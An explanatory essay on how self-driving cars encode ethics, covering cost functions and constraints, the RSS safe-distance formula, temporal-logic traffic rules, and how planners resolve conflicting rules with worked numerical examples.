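# Rules or harm minimisation in self-driving cars, and why moral situations are hard to program

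## How a self-driving car chooses, and where rules and consequences enter

In a self-driving car, software steers, accelerates and brakes. In doing so, it makes decisions that human drivers make without much thought, such as how closely to follow the van ahead, how much room to leave a cyclist, and whether to cross a painted line to get past a fallen branch. Each decision shifts some risk from one person to another, and Goodall (2014), in *Machine Ethics and Automated Vehicles*, considers any such transfer an ethical matter, whether or not a crash follows.

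Engineers can settle these choices in two broad ways. In a rule-based design, fixed requirements decide most of what the car may do, and a ranking decides which requirement takes priority when they conflict. In a harm-minimising design, the software estimates how much harm each possible motion might cause and chooses the motion with the lowest estimate. Many systems do some of both. Sceptics argue that moral situations contain so many features, in so many combinations, that no program could settle them all in advance. The strength of this objection depends partly on where in the machine a moral standard would have to go.

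### One decision cycle

The software works in a loop. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026) describes the classical version, which dominated the field for more than two decades. Cameras, radar, satellite positioning and lidar (a scanner that measures distances with laser light) collect raw data. The software locates the car on a map, detects and classifies the objects around it, and predicts where the moving ones will go over the next several seconds. The planner then chooses the car's motion for the next few seconds, and a controller turns that motion into commands for steering, throttle and brakes. In many newer cars, a neural network trained on recorded driving does several or all of these jobs at once.

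Suppose a car doing 40 km/h comes up behind a cyclist on a two-lane street. The perception system detects a bicycle 25 metres ahead and an oncoming car 120 metres away. The prediction system forecasts that the cyclist will continue straight, with some chance of a wobble, and that the two cars will meet in about five seconds. The planner then generates candidate trajectories, each consisting of a path and the speed at each point along it. One stays behind the bicycle, another passes it closely within the lane, and a third swings wide over the centre line. The planner selects one, and the controller carries out only the first small part of it before new measurements arrive and the cycle repeats.

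*Verifying Autoware Controller Node by Combining Model Verification and Runtime Monitoring* (2026) describes the same structure in Autoware, an open-source driving system. Autoware's trajectory is a series of waypoints, and the controller computes a steering angle and an acceleration to follow them. The controller receives the car's measured position, heading and speed, and uses them to correct its commands at each step. These measurements also go back to perception, completing the larger feedback loop.

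*Exceptional Driving Principles for Autonomous Vehicles* (D'Amato, Dancel and colleagues, 2022) puts the usual planning horizon at about ten seconds. According to Goodall, a passenger car needs three seconds to stop from 100 km/h, and a loaded tractor-trailer needs eight, so the planner's choice covers more or less the whole of an emergency. Most of the moral content of driving would also have to go into that choice, but the planner has only the information that earlier steps pass on. For example, a standard that treats children differently from adults has no effect in a car whose perception system labels both only as "pedestrian".

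### The choice as an optimisation problem

A self-driving car usually chooses among candidate trajectories by giving each one a number and taking the lowest. The formula that produces the number is called a cost function, and engineers write its value as *J*. In *Implementable Ethics for Autonomous Vehicles*, Gerdes and Thornton (2016) build one up from two simple goals: following the desired path and avoiding abrupt steering.

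$$J = C_1 \sum_{i=1}^{N} e(i)^2 \; + \; C_2 \sum_{j=1}^{N-1} \left|\delta(j+1) - \delta(j)\right|$$

The planner looks at *N* moments in the near future. At moment *i*, the path error *e(i)* is the predicted distance between the car and the path it should be on. Squaring the error makes one large error count more than several small ones, and treats left and right alike. The steering angle at moment *j* is *δ(j)*, and the second sum adds up how far the steering moves across the *N* − 1 gaps between moments. The engineers choose the weights *C₁* and *C₂*, which set how much staying on the path matters relative to steering gently.

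For example, a car that has drifted 0.4 metres to the left of its path might have two ways back, each with a steering angle for three moments. The quick return uses angles of 3, −2 and 0 degrees, and the gentle one uses 1, 0.5 and 0 degrees.

| Trajectory | Path errors (m) | Sum of squared errors | Total steering change (degrees) | *J* if *C₁* = 100, *C₂* = 1 | *J* if *C₁* = 100, *C₂* = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
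| Quick return | 0.4, 0.1, 0.0 | 0.17 | 7 | 24 | 38 |
| Gentle return | 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 | 0.29 | 1 | 30 | 32 |

The car snaps back to its path when the steering weight is low. If an engineer raises that one number, the car eases back instead, on the same road and with the same sensors.

Working planners add more terms. The survey *Self-Driving Cars* (2019) describes the cost function of a car called Bertha, which rewards keeping to the middle of the driving corridor at a set speed and penalises strong acceleration, abrupt changes of acceleration and fast turning. The planner in *A Framework for Ethical Decision-Making in Automated Vehicles through Human Reasons-based Supervision* (2025) adds up path length, smoothness, clearance from obstacles, and a penalty for entering areas that traffic rules prohibit, so it weighs breaking those rules against the other terms.

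Some requirements don't suit a price. For these the planner has constraints, conditions that a trajectory must meet whatever its cost, and the full problem becomes:

$$\text{minimise } J(\tau) \quad \text{subject to} \quad g_k(\tau) \le 0, \quad k = 1, \dots, m$$

Here *τ* stands for a trajectory, and each of the *m* functions *g* measures how far that trajectory goes past some limit. For a speed limit, *g* is the car's speed minus the limit, so any positive value means speeding and rules the trajectory out. *Optimizing Passenger Comfort in Cost Functions for Trajectory Planning* (2018) treats speed limits and other traffic rules as constraints of this kind. Physics supplies other constraints, such as the tightest turn the car can make. If the drifting example also had a cyclist close by on the right, a constraint could require the car to keep a metre and a half away. If the quick return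 broke that constraint, the planner would reject it and take the gentle return, even though the gentle return has a worse score, 30 against 24.

An engineer might try to get the same effect by giving a collision a million times more weight than a turn of the wheel. Gerdes and Thornton advise against this. When some weights are orders of magnitude larger than others, the mathematics can become poorly conditioned, and the car may then make extreme or rapidly changing movements. A very large weight also obscures the designers' intention that the car should avoid the collision however abrupt the steering has to be.

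Sometimes no trajectory satisfies every constraint. Planners commonly handle this with soft constraints, which they may break for a specified penalty when they cannot meet them. Gerdes and Thornton simulate several versions of this approach with a car that encounters an obstacle in its lane.

### Two families of moral theory

In consequentialist moral theories, an act is right because of its results. The best-known is act consequentialism, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentialism* defines as the claim that an act is right if and only if no other act open to the agent would produce a better balance of good over bad. In deontological theories, some acts are required or forbidden even when another act would have better results. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia's *Deontological Ethics* (2007), in the most familiar forms of deontology an agent may not do a forbidden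 act even to prevent other people from doing several acts of the same kind.

The trolley problem, from the philosophers Philippa Foot and Judith Jarvis Thomson, shows how rules and consequences can conflict. A runaway trolley will kill five workers unless a bystander turns it onto a side track, where it will kill one. In a second version, the only way to save the five is to push a large man off a bridge into the trolley's path. The numbers are the same, yet many people who would turn the trolley refuse to push the man. A car might have to choose between hitting a pedestrian who has stepped out and swerving into oncoming traffic. Goodall thinks the trolley problem is too easy to represent driving, since it has one decision and known outcomes. Roff (2018), in *The folly of trolleys*, goes further and calls it a distraction, because a car makes a long sequence of decisions under uncertainty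 and the moral choices lie with the engineers who set its objectives.

Gerdes and Thornton match the two parts of the optimisation problem, costs and constraints, to two families of ethical theory. They consider choosing the inputs that minimise a cost directly analogous to consequentialism, and to act consequentialism in particular, because the controller works out the best action afresh for each situation. Constraints work like deontological rules, because the controller may not break one however much that would reduce *J*. They conclude that neither costs nor constraints are enough alone. A cost function for harm would need enormous amounts of information about everyone nearby, while a car with only hard constraints can end up unable to move. They start with a constraint against collisions and combine it with costs for mobility and for breaches of traffic law.

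Matching cost functions to consequentialism and constraints to deontology is a good guide to the mathematics but a looser moral classification, especially for cost functions. A penalty for crossing a centre line penalises breaking a rule, and it can be set without working out what the crossing would lead to. Similarly, a moral theory can count violations of rights as bad outcomes and rank them ahead of every other loss, and some philosophers have argued that any plausible moral theory can take a consequentialist form. Constraints fit deontology better. A constraint against collisions applies to the car's own trajectory and gives no credit for preventing a crash between two other vehicles, which is close to how deontologists describe a duty. Gerdes and Thornton openly accept this, proposing that the car be responsible for not starting a collision but have no general duty to prevent harm.

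Engineers also can't determine from the mathematics alone which norms to treat as costs and which as constraints. In 2016 Gerdes and Thornton treated traffic laws as costs, arguing that human drivers visibly weigh speed limits and painted lines against getting where they are going. Six years later, Gerdes, D'Amato and colleagues argued that cars should obey every explicit traffic rule unless breaking it is necessary to avoid an imminent collision.

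### What the car computes, what justifies the design, and how others judge the result

The people who build a car that follows rules are not necessarily deontologists. There are three separate questions here: what the car computes while driving, what justified building it to compute that, and how courts, regulators and the public should judge what it did.

The first two also differ in ordinary ethics. *The Role(s) of Rules in Consequentialist Ethics* (Hooker, 2020) distinguishes a decision procedure, which is a way of deciding what to do, from a criterion of rightness, which is what makes an act right. Hooker reports that nearly all consequentialists reject the procedure of calculating every option's expected value (the value of each possible outcome times its probability, added up) and choosing the highest. People often don't know all their options, the possible outcomes, or how likely and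 how good or bad those outcomes are. Finding out can take more effort than a better choice would justify. People also miscalculate when hurried and favour themselves. And if everyone reasoned this way, nobody could rely on anyone else to keep a promise. So consequentialists recommend living mostly by rules, because they expect this to produce better results.

The problem of ignorance applies almost entirely to a car as well. Self-interest takes a different form, since a computer has no life of its own to protect, but its cost function may favour the passengers. The point about reliance applies especially strongly, because a pedestrian stepping onto a crossing needs to know that the car will stop and has no way to check its calculations.

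A car that only applies rules may still have an entirely consequentialist justification. Its makers could compare several sets of rules in simulation and keep the set that led to the fewest injuries. This would resemble rule consequentialism, on which an act is permissible if the rules with the best consequences permit it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule Consequentialism* quotes George Berkeley, who held in 1712 that rules should be chosen for the welfare of humanity and that people should then act on the rules themselves. Act and rule consequentialists could approve the same car but disagree about a case where it kept to a rule and breaking the rule would have saved someone. Act consequentialists would judge what the car did wrong even if its design was the best available, while rule consequentialists would judge it right.

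Waymo, the robotaxi company, illustrates both of the first two questions. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes a learned model that proposes trajectories and a separate layer that checks each one against hard physical constraints and traffic laws, so the system works at least partly by checking rules. But Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) justifies the system by its results, citing more than a tenfold reduction in serious-injury crashes compared with human drivers.

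Legal judgement after a crash follows yet another standard. D'Amato and colleagues argue that programming choices should meet the same test of reasonableness as a human driver's actions, and they find nothing in American traffic codes or appeal decisions that obliges a driver to weigh the overall social impact of a crash. On their reading, a car could choose the trajectory with the least total expected harm and still breach the duty of care it owed to the person it hit, and statistics about the fleet wouldn't excuse that breach.

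### Three tests for an implementable standard

A standard of conduct, whatever theory lies behind it, is useful to the people building a car only if they can implement it. Designers must be able to state it exactly, the car must be able to compute what it requires from sensor data in time to act, and engineers must be able to check the resulting behaviour before release.

Driving rules are hard to state exactly because the law depends on words that people interpret as they go. The Uniform Vehicle Code, the model for American state traffic codes, requires a following distance that is "reasonable and prudent", but D'Amato and colleagues point out that the car needs a number. Goodall likewise notes that a computer can use "obstruction" and "safe" only once somebody has defined them. Harm-minimising designs need definitions too, because "least harm" is no more exact than "due care" until someone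 has said what counts as harm and how to weigh a broken leg against a small chance of a death.

A standard can be exact and still require facts the car doesn't have, or more calculation than it has time for. At 100 km/h a car covers about 28 metres every second. Waymo found that models able to reason about a scene in words and images are too slow for real-time control, and uses them to give hints to a faster system. As for missing facts, Gerdes and Thornton noted in 2016 that object classification was never fully accurate and might leave out a person's posture, which affects how badly a collision would hurt them.

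Developers can't test a car in every situation it may meet before release, because the number of situations is, according to Nebot and Berrio Perez, effectively unbounded. Waymo runs its software through simulated traffic that reacts to the car, uses a second system to look for bad driving, and releases an update only after a safety review finds no unreasonable risk. The Autoware study takes a more mathematical approach, combining verification of a model of the controller with monitoring of the real controller as it runs. This monitoring can catch faults on the road, but only after release. The software's design also affects how much a check can reveal. Waymo warns that when a single network turns raw pixels into steering commands, engineers have trouble seeing how it reached a decision.

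Gerdes and Thornton's own rules show that passing the tests can mean accepting worse outcomes. They begin from Isaac Asimov's fictional First Law of Robotics, under which a robot may not injure a human being or, through inaction, allow one to come to harm. To follow that law, a car would need a concept of harm and a forecast of who will suffer it. So they replace harm with collision, and their first rule is that an automated vehicle should not collide with a pedestrian or cyclist. To apply this rule, the car only has to sort objects into categories, which they thought the sensors of the day could do, though with some mistakes. They concede that the substitution will sometimes give the worse result, for instance when the car does great damage to property to spare a pedestrian a minor injury.

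## Writing driving rules that a machine can follow

A rule against collisions says little about how a car should drive, because a collision usually follows from choices the car made seconds earlier, such as how closely to follow the vehicle ahead. German traffic law requires drivers to stay far enough back to stop safely if the vehicle ahead suddenly brakes. Like the American rule to keep a "reasonable and prudent" distance, this needs translating before the car's planning software can use it. *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability* (Esterle, Gressenbuch and Knoll, 2020) divides the translation into two steps. Codification turns the rule into a logical statement, with terms like "safe distance" as placeholders. Concretisation then supplies a calculation for each placeholder.

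### A safe distance in metres

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) is a set of driving rules from the company Mobileye. In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) wanted rules that engineers could prove a car follows, because they thought road testing could never supply enough evidence. They estimated that showing a car makes a fatal error less than once in a billion hours would take about 30 billion miles of driving, and any change to the planner's code would mean starting the test again.

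RSS has five rules. A car must not hit another from behind, cut in recklessly, or insist on right of way that another driver fails to give. It must take care where it can't see far, and it must avoid an accident whenever it can do so without causing another. For the first rule, Shalev-Shwartz and his co-authors imagine the worst case they consider reasonable. The front car brakes hard. The car behind takes a moment to respond, may even be speeding up during that moment, and then brakes to a stop. The gap is safe if the cars still don't touch, and the smallest safe gap is:

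$$d_{\min} = \left[\, v_r\,\rho \;+\; \tfrac{1}{2}\,a_{\text{max,accel}}\,\rho^2 \;+\; \frac{(v_r + \rho\, a_{\text{max,accel}})^2}{2\,a_{\text{min,brake}}} \;-\; \frac{v_f^2}{2\,a_{\text{max,brake}}} \right]_+$$

The speeds of the rear and front cars are *v_r* and *v_f*, and *ρ* is the rear car's response time. The first term is the distance the rear car covers during that time at its current speed. The second is the extra distance it covers if it accelerates at *a_max,accel* throughout that time. The third is its stopping distance from the resulting higher speed if it brakes at *a_min,brake*, the weakest braking it will apply. The last term subtracts the front car's stopping distance at *a_max,brake*, the hardest the rear car assumes the front car might brake. The small plus sign means that a negative result is replaced with zero.

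Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h). The rear car takes 1 second to respond, might accelerate at 2 m/s² during that second, and then brakes at 4 m/s², while the front car brakes at 8 m/s². The four terms come to 20 + 1 + 60.5 − 25, so the safe distance is 56.5 metres. The planner can treat this as an ordinary constraint that 56.5 minus the actual gap in metres must not exceed zero.

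RSS also specifies what the car must do when the gap becomes too small, for instance because another vehicle has cut in. After the response time, the car must brake at *a_min,brake* or harder until the gap is safe again. If it stops before then, it must stay stopped until the gap is safe. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove by induction that a car following this procedure never hits the car in front. The car starts with a safe gap. At the moment the gap stops being safe, there is still just enough room for the required braking to prevent a collision. The car therefore either regains a safe gap or stops safely, and the same argument then applies again.

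The car can run this check on each neighbouring vehicle separately and obey the strictest limit on its acceleration. This keeps the computation small, but it works only because none of the limits ever requires the car to speed up. If RSS also required a car to accelerate when someone approached fast from behind, the car could be required to brake and accelerate at once, and its designers would need a way to rank those requirements.

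*Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) describes RSS in the language of KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for systems that combine continuous motion with discrete decisions, and uses it to prove that cars following RSS in a lane don't collide.

Among other assumptions, these proofs require the rear car to have the weaker brakes, because the formula compares only where the two cars end up. Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019), in *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*, point out that a rear car with better brakes could pass through the front car on the way and still, on paper, stop behind it. For example, if the braking rates above are swapped, so that the rear car brakes at 8 m/s² and the front car at 4, the formula gives a safe distance of only 1.25 metres. But in the first second the rear car travels up to 21 metres and the front car only 18, so they collide before the rear car starts braking.

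### The judgement inside the numbers

The formula is exact, but someone has to choose the numbers that go into it.

| Assumption, with the others as in the example | Safe distance at 20 m/s |
|---|---|
| As in the example | 56.5 m |
| Rear car brakes at 6 m/s² instead of 4 | 36.3 m |
| Rear car responds in 0.5 s instead of 1 s | 40.4 m |
| Front car may brake at 10 m/s² instead of 8 | 61.5 m |
| Front car may stop instantly | 81.5 m |

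Assuming that the rear car brakes at 6 m/s² instead of 4 shortens the gap by 20 metres. Physical limits don't determine the choice, since the front car in the example can brake at 8. A longer gap lets the rear car brake gently, which is more comfortable for its passengers and safer for whoever is behind it. But a longer gap also takes up more road, and other drivers will keep moving into it. A designer who picks 4 or 6 is deciding how to divide risk and inconvenience among these people, although in the code the number looks like a fact about brakes.

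Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge that assuming a very high braking rate for the front car makes the guarantee hold in more cases, but at the extreme the car must treat every vehicle ahead as if it were standing still, which would stop traffic from flowing. They argue that regulators should set the values, with different ones for robots and humans and for dry roads and ice. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) describes RSS as an obligation to avoid aggressive driving combined with a permission to drive assertively, and treats the line between the two as dependent on what a particular society accepts.

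Existing custom gives some guidance on where to draw that line. *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning*, a survey by Manas, Keser and Knoll (October 2025), mentions a German rule of thumb that the gap in metres should be half the speedometer reading. At 72 km/h that is 36 metres, almost exactly what RSS gives if the rear car brakes at 6 m/s². When Esterle and colleagues applied their own version of the safe-distance rule to recorded traffic, drivers were too close about 8% of the time at a German merge and about 4% at a Chinese one. About a quarter of lane changes left too little room for the vehicle behind. These percentages also depend on the assumed reaction time. They were much higher than in an earlier study, and Esterle and colleagues attribute the difference to including a reaction time of one second.

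### Rules about sequences

A minimum gap applies at every moment, so a single inequality can express it. Other rules concern the order of events. To detect illegal overtaking, for example, a computer must recognise that a car was behind another, then beside it, then in front. Researchers often write such rules in temporal logic, which adds a few operators to the ordinary "and", "or", "not" and "if … then". "Always" (□) means that a statement holds at every moment from now on, and "eventually" (◇) that it holds at some moment. "*A* until *B*" (*A* U *B*) means that *B* becomes true at some moment and *A* holds until then. A variant called metric temporal logic adds time limits, such as "within three seconds".

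The Vienna Convention on Road Traffic, the treaty behind many national traffic codes, forbids overtaking on the right except in congested traffic. *From Specifications to Behavior* (2019) translates this into a formula that prohibits the following sequence outside congestion: a car is behind another vehicle until it is to that vehicle's right, then stays to the right until it is in front. Because "until" sets no time limit, the formula applies however long the manoeuvre takes.

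Esterle and colleagues give a general method for formalising German traffic law. They split each rule into a premise, which says when it applies, and a conclusion, which says what the car must then do. Next they look for exceptions and add "and this exception does not apply" to the premise for each one. The result has the form □(premise ⇒ conclusion). Finally, they break the premise and conclusion into terms that software can evaluate.

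The law often gives no number for those terms. German law relaxes several lane rules in dense traffic, but the three researchers found no official density that a car could use, so they counted traffic as dense when a vehicle had at least eight others within 20 metres. The law also requires an overtaking car to be "substantially" faster than the one it passes. A court had set this difference at 10 km/h for trucks, and the researchers used the same figure for cars. They also found two rules that contradict each other. Drivers must let each other in one by one where a lane ends, but traffic on a motorway's main carriageway has right of way, and the code doesn't specify which rule is the exception.

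### An exception, written out

Consider a truck unloading in a narrow street with a solid centre line. The line forbids crossing, yet after a while most drivers would check for oncoming traffic and go round. Morignot and Nashashibi (2012), in *An ontology-based approach to relax traffic regulation for autonomous vehicle assistance*, wrote a machine rule for this case. It permits the illegal move if the car has stopped behind another vehicle in its lane, its waiting time has run out, and the opposite lane is clear. With the recipe above, the rule and its exception look like this, where ∧ means "and" and ¬ means "not":

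$$\Box\big(\neg(\text{blocked} \wedge \text{waited} \wedge \text{clear}) \Rightarrow \neg\,\text{cross}\big)$$

In words: always, unless the lane is blocked, the car has waited long enough and the other lane is clear, the car does not cross the line. This seems right, but it would strand the car. To return to its own lane, the car has to cross the line a second time, and by then the truck is behind it. Its lane is no longer blocked, so the exception no longer applies, and the formula orders the car to stay on the wrong side of the road. A better version restricts only leaving the lane, and adds a condition for the rest of the manoeuvre:

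$$\Box\big(\neg(\text{blocked} \wedge \text{waited} \wedge \text{clear}) \Rightarrow \neg\,\text{leave}\big) \;\wedge\; \Box\big(\text{leave} \Rightarrow (\text{clear}\;\mathsf{U}\;\text{back})\big)$$

The second half requires that whenever the car leaves its lane, the opposite lane stays clear until the car returns. A planner can check this only against its traffic forecast, so the forecast has to cover the whole manoeuvre.

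The terms still need definitions, and Morignot and Nashashibi's rule leaves some of them to other programs. It stores the waiting time as an emotion, so that the car may cross once its state changes from "Relaxed" to "Nervous", but some other program has to decide when that happens. They say that how long a driver should wait is a question for cognitive psychology. Their logic also couldn't express "there is no vehicle in this lane", so another program has to keep a list of clear lanes. The rule doesn't check why the vehicle ahead has stopped, so as written it would let a "Nervous" car pull out around the last vehicle in a queue at a red light.

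Another way to write an exception is to put it in the rule's conclusion, as an alternative way to comply. Manas and Paschke (2023), in *Legal Compliance Checking of Autonomous Driving with Formalized Traffic Rule Exceptions*, do this for a car waiting at a red light with an emergency vehicle behind it. The car must either stop before the line or, if a priority vehicle is behind it, cross the line to make way. They count a car as stopped if its speed is below 0.1 m/s, and a vehicle as "in front" or "behind" if it is in the same lane and within a metre. For brevity, they leave out a check that the emergency vehicle's lights or siren are on, so their formula also lets the car cross for an ambulance with both off.

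Their program took about 2.7 seconds on average to evaluate a rule. A car at 20 m/s travels 54 metres in that time. They suggest checking exceptions only when the scene includes something relevant, such as a pedestrian or a priority vehicle. This would save time if there were only a few exceptions, but it doesn't settle whether the list ever ends.

### The work of writing a whole traffic code

Each of these rules took experts some effort, and a traffic code has hundreds. *TR2MTL* (2024) reports that researchers had written formulas by hand for selected rules on motorways, intersections, safe distances and overtaking, and it proposes having a language model write them instead. In their October 2025 survey, Manas and colleagues found that most research still covers only a subset of the rules, and they call encoding even one jurisdiction's full code and keeping it up to date "daunting". Language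 models could work directly from the legal text, but they may add rules that aren't in it or get exceptions wrong. The survey describes a safer method in which lawyers write rules in a restricted form of English and a program converts them into logic in a fixed way.

In *Towards Lawful Autonomous Driving* (April 2026), Jian, Yu and colleagues also consider hand-written rule bases laborious to build and maintain. They divided five Chinese legal documents into 310 provisions. They built a tree of 227 labels for features of a traffic scene, such as "T-intersection", and trained a language model to decide which labels each provision mentions. In use, the car's perception system supplies the labels for the current scene, and the program retrieves every provision whose labels are all present. The language model then turns those provisions into lists of what the car must and must not do.

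They tested this on 5,897 recorded scenarios, which contained 896 different combinations of labels. The scores below are F1 scores, which run from 0 to 1 and fall when a system includes wrong items or misses right ones.

| Task | Best earlier method | Jian and colleagues | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching provisions to scene labels | 0.513 | 0.804 | 29.1 |
| Deriving what the car must do | 0.364 | 0.733 | 36.9 |
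| Deriving what the car must not do | 0.390 | 0.772 | 38.2 |

The gains are large, but the derived requirements are still far from something a car could treat as hard constraints. The last two rows measure how many words these requirements share with ones that people wrote, and a requirement can share nearly all its words with the correct one but still lack the "not". People also still had to label the 310 provisions and write the correct requirements for the test. When a law changes, though, someone only has to label the new provision, which is much less work than rewriting a formula and checking it against all the others.

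### "Never change course" is not a rule set

Some comparisons of rules with harm minimisation avoid this work by using a very simple rule. Pickering and Burnham (2022), in *Predicting Autonomous Vehicle Collision Injury Severity Levels for Ethical Decision Making and Path Planning*, simulate a car heading for a rigid barrier, with up to four pedestrians on the only other path. Their utilitarian algorithm estimates an injury cost for each path and chooses the path with the lower cost. Their deontological algorithm, which they attribute to Kant, has only one instruction, never to change the intended course. Over 15 runs with one person in the car, the total cost was 1,096 for the utilitarian algorithm and 1,406 for the deontological one. With two people in the car, the totals were 1,531 and 2,150.

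The utilitarian algorithm couldn't have lost, because the score was the quantity it minimises. In three of the 15 runs in each set there were no pedestrians, and the "Kantian" car drove its passengers into the barrier with an empty path beside it. Those three runs account for 281 of the 310 points between the algorithms when the car had one occupant, and for 430 of the 619 when it had two. The rest comes from runs in which the utilitarian car steered into one or two pedestrians to spare the people inside. Many deontologists would object to steering into pedestrians, but none of the familiar deontological theories forbids steering into an empty lane, and the fifth rule of RSS requires it.

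The instruction to hold course seems to come from the trolley problem, where doing nothing lets the trolley run on. A self-driving car has no such default, because its software is steering even when the car goes straight. Using this instruction to represent rules also distorts any comparison of what engineers can build. It makes rules look easy to program, because a car can hold its course without detecting anything, but the solid-line exception alone requires the car to predict oncoming traffic and work out why the vehicle ahead has stopped. It also makes rules look more harmful than they are, because cars that follow it crash in situations where a car following ordinary traffic rules would have steered away.

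### How much common sense a rule needs

Goodall's better objection to rules is that people apply them with common sense, while a computer can only follow them literally. Under Asimov's First Law, for instance, a car might not brake before a crash, because braking would harm its passengers by giving them whiplash. Designers can add or clarify rules, but Goodall doubts that any set could cover every situation. The solid-line formula that stranded the car is a small example, since nobody who read the rule in English would think it forbade driving back.

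One reply is that the rules don't have to contain all the common sense, because perception software can supply some of it. Manas and colleagues describe several systems that combine neural networks with stored knowledge about traffic. One uses a scene's context to infer objects that the sensors may have missed, and its first prediction was right 87% of the time on recorded driving data. Another represents a scene as a network of relations among vehicles and pedestrians, drawing on everyday and expert knowledge. Software like this could help distinguish an unloading truck from one waiting at a light, and the rule could then use "unloading" as a term.

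The reply works when a term's meaning is clear but the car has trouble recognising what it refers to. It works less well when the car recognises everything correctly but the rule itself is wrong, as in the whiplash case. Designers then have to change the rule, for example by banning collisions instead of harm, as Gerdes and Thornton did.

Jian and colleagues tested 20 self-driving systems at a Chinese driving competition, using 15 situations designed to provoke traffic violations. More than half of the systems failed to yield properly to those with priority, such as emergency vehicles and pedestrians at marked crossings, and 85% made illegal manoeuvres across lane markings. The researchers suspect that many of the systems represent other road users only as physical objects, without recording who has priority over whom.

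## What the car does when its rules conflict

A car can recognise everything on the road, have a correct formula for every rule, and still be unable to obey all the rules at once. Suppose a car 1.8 metres wide comes up behind a slow cyclist in a lane 3.5 metres wide with a solid centre line. The cyclist takes up the 0.8 metres nearest the kerb. The car's rules are to stay in its lane, leave a cyclist 1.5 metres of room, and not hold up the traffic behind. It can follow any two of these but not all three. If it stays behind the cyclist, it holds up traffic. If it passes without leaving its lane, it gives the cyclist too little room. If it passes with 1.5 metres of room, it crosses the centre line by 0.6 metres.

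When no trajectory satisfies every hard constraint, engineers call the problem infeasible. A planner with only hard constraints then has no trajectory to return, although the car is still moving and has to do something. Gerdes and Thornton point out that each new constraint makes infeasibility more likely. This is because constraints can only remove trajectories from the planner's options.

Designers can't prevent every conflict by checking the rules in advance. In *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic* (2026), Halder, Kiltz and colleagues give three causes of conflict: other road users break the rules, the specifications are too strict, or the designers' assumptions are wrong. Checking the rules alone would reveal only the second. Most conflicts are much milder than a trolley problem. Gerdes and Thornton give the example of a car that could avoid a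 crash by crossing a double yellow line.

### Soft constraints and three ranked rules

The usual remedy is to let the planner break a constraint at a price. For each constraint, the engineers add a slack variable *s*, which is the amount by which the trajectory may exceed the limit, and a weight *w*, which is the price per unit of slack:

$$\text{minimise } J(\tau) + \sum_{k=1}^{m} w_k s_k \quad \text{subject to} \quad g_k(\tau) \le s_k, \quad s_k \ge 0$$

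If the weights are high enough, the planner keeps every slack at zero whenever it can. When it can't, it chooses the violations with the lowest total penalty, so it always has a trajectory to return. Gerdes and Thornton describe the result as a hybrid of the two families of moral theory, in which the car follows its rules until they conflict and then compares penalties.

They apply this to three ranked rules, modelled on Asimov's laws:

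1. The car should not collide with a pedestrian or cyclist.
2. It should not collide with another vehicle, unless avoiding that collision would break the first rule.
3. It should not collide with any other object, unless avoiding that collision would break the first or second rule.

Gerdes and Thornton would enforce the ranking by giving the higher rules larger slack weights. Whether this works depends on the weights and the size of each violation. Suppose a planner measures a collision by how far the two shapes would overlap, and sets a penalty of 100 per metre for a pedestrian and 10 per metre for a vehicle. Overlapping a van by 2 metres gives a penalty of 20, while overlapping a pedestrian by 10 centimetres gives only 10, so the car clips the pedestrian. Raising the pedestrian's weight to 1,000 fixes this case, but a one-centimetre overlap would still give a penalty of only 10.

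A ranking of rules must also include the driver's commands. Asimov's second law requires a robot to obey humans unless doing so would injure someone. Gerdes and Thornton note that the emergency button in the automated cars they knew reversed this order. It let a driver take control at any time, even just before a crash that the car might have avoided. They leave open whether obeying the driver or preventing injury should come first.

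Gerdes and Thornton consider a fourth rule, which would make the car obey traffic law unless this conflicted with the first three. They prefer to treat breaking the law as a penalty that the car weighs against its other goals. Google's early self-driving cars had trouble at four-way stops because they waited for other drivers to stop completely, and many drivers only slowed down. Google also programmed its cars to exceed the speed limit where this was safer. Gerdes and Thornton argue that cars that apply the law more rigidly than people do could slow traffic and lose public acceptance, though they admit that a machine programmed to bend the law is "somewhat unsettling". This evidence is about what drivers tolerate from each other, and they may tolerate less from a company that programs the same violation into thousands of cars.

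### The blocked lane

Gerdes and Thornton simulated a car on a two-lane road with an obstacle blocking its lane. The car can brake to a stop, pass on the left through the oncoming lane, or pass on the right along the shoulder. Its cost function rewards staying in the middle of the lane and steering smoothly.

If an obstacle blocks the lane and both lane edges are hard constraints, the car stops and stays there. It has obeyed every rule, but its passengers are stuck and it adds to the obstruction for everyone behind. If the lane edges are soft constraints, the car can cross them at a penalty and go around the obstacle. In a passing zone, the engineers set a low penalty for crossing to the left and keep the hard constraint against collisions, so the car passes only when no one is coming. Where poor visibility makes the oncoming lane dangerous, they keep that penalty high, and the car uses the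 shoulder instead. They could also allow the car onto the shoulder only after it has stopped and found no other way forward.

If the rule against crossing the line is a hard constraint, the car can still satisfy every constraint by stopping. With a soft constraint, it crosses because the penalty for crossing is smaller than the penalty for staying put. The soft constraint therefore trades off crossing against delay, and someone has to decide how much delay justifies crossing a line.

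### Prices and strict rankings

Suppose a car's planner gives a trajectory 1 penalty point for each second of waiting and 60 points for crossing a solid line. Behind a stopped van, the car will cross the line if the predicted wait is longer than 60 seconds. If the designers instead use a lexicographic order with the line first, the planner compares trajectories by whether they cross the line and considers waiting time only to break ties. Every trajectory that stays in the lane then ranks above every trajectory that crosses, so the car never crosses, even if the driver has abandoned the van.

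Neither design matches what most people would want. Under the points system, crossing the line always counts the same as a one-minute wait, whether the road ahead is a clear straight or a blind bend. Under the ranking, the car won't cross the line to avoid a delay, however long. Designers can soften the ranking by splitting the lower rule in two, with "don't wait more than three minutes" ranked above the line rule and "wait as little as possible" below it. But they would then have to choose the three-minute limit, much as they had to choose the 60 points.

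A penalty can sometimes reproduce a ranking exactly. If each second of waiting counts as one point, no wait ever exceeds 1,000 seconds, and the car either crosses the line or doesn't, any penalty above 1,000 points for crossing will work. This is because crossing could save at most 1,000 points of waiting.

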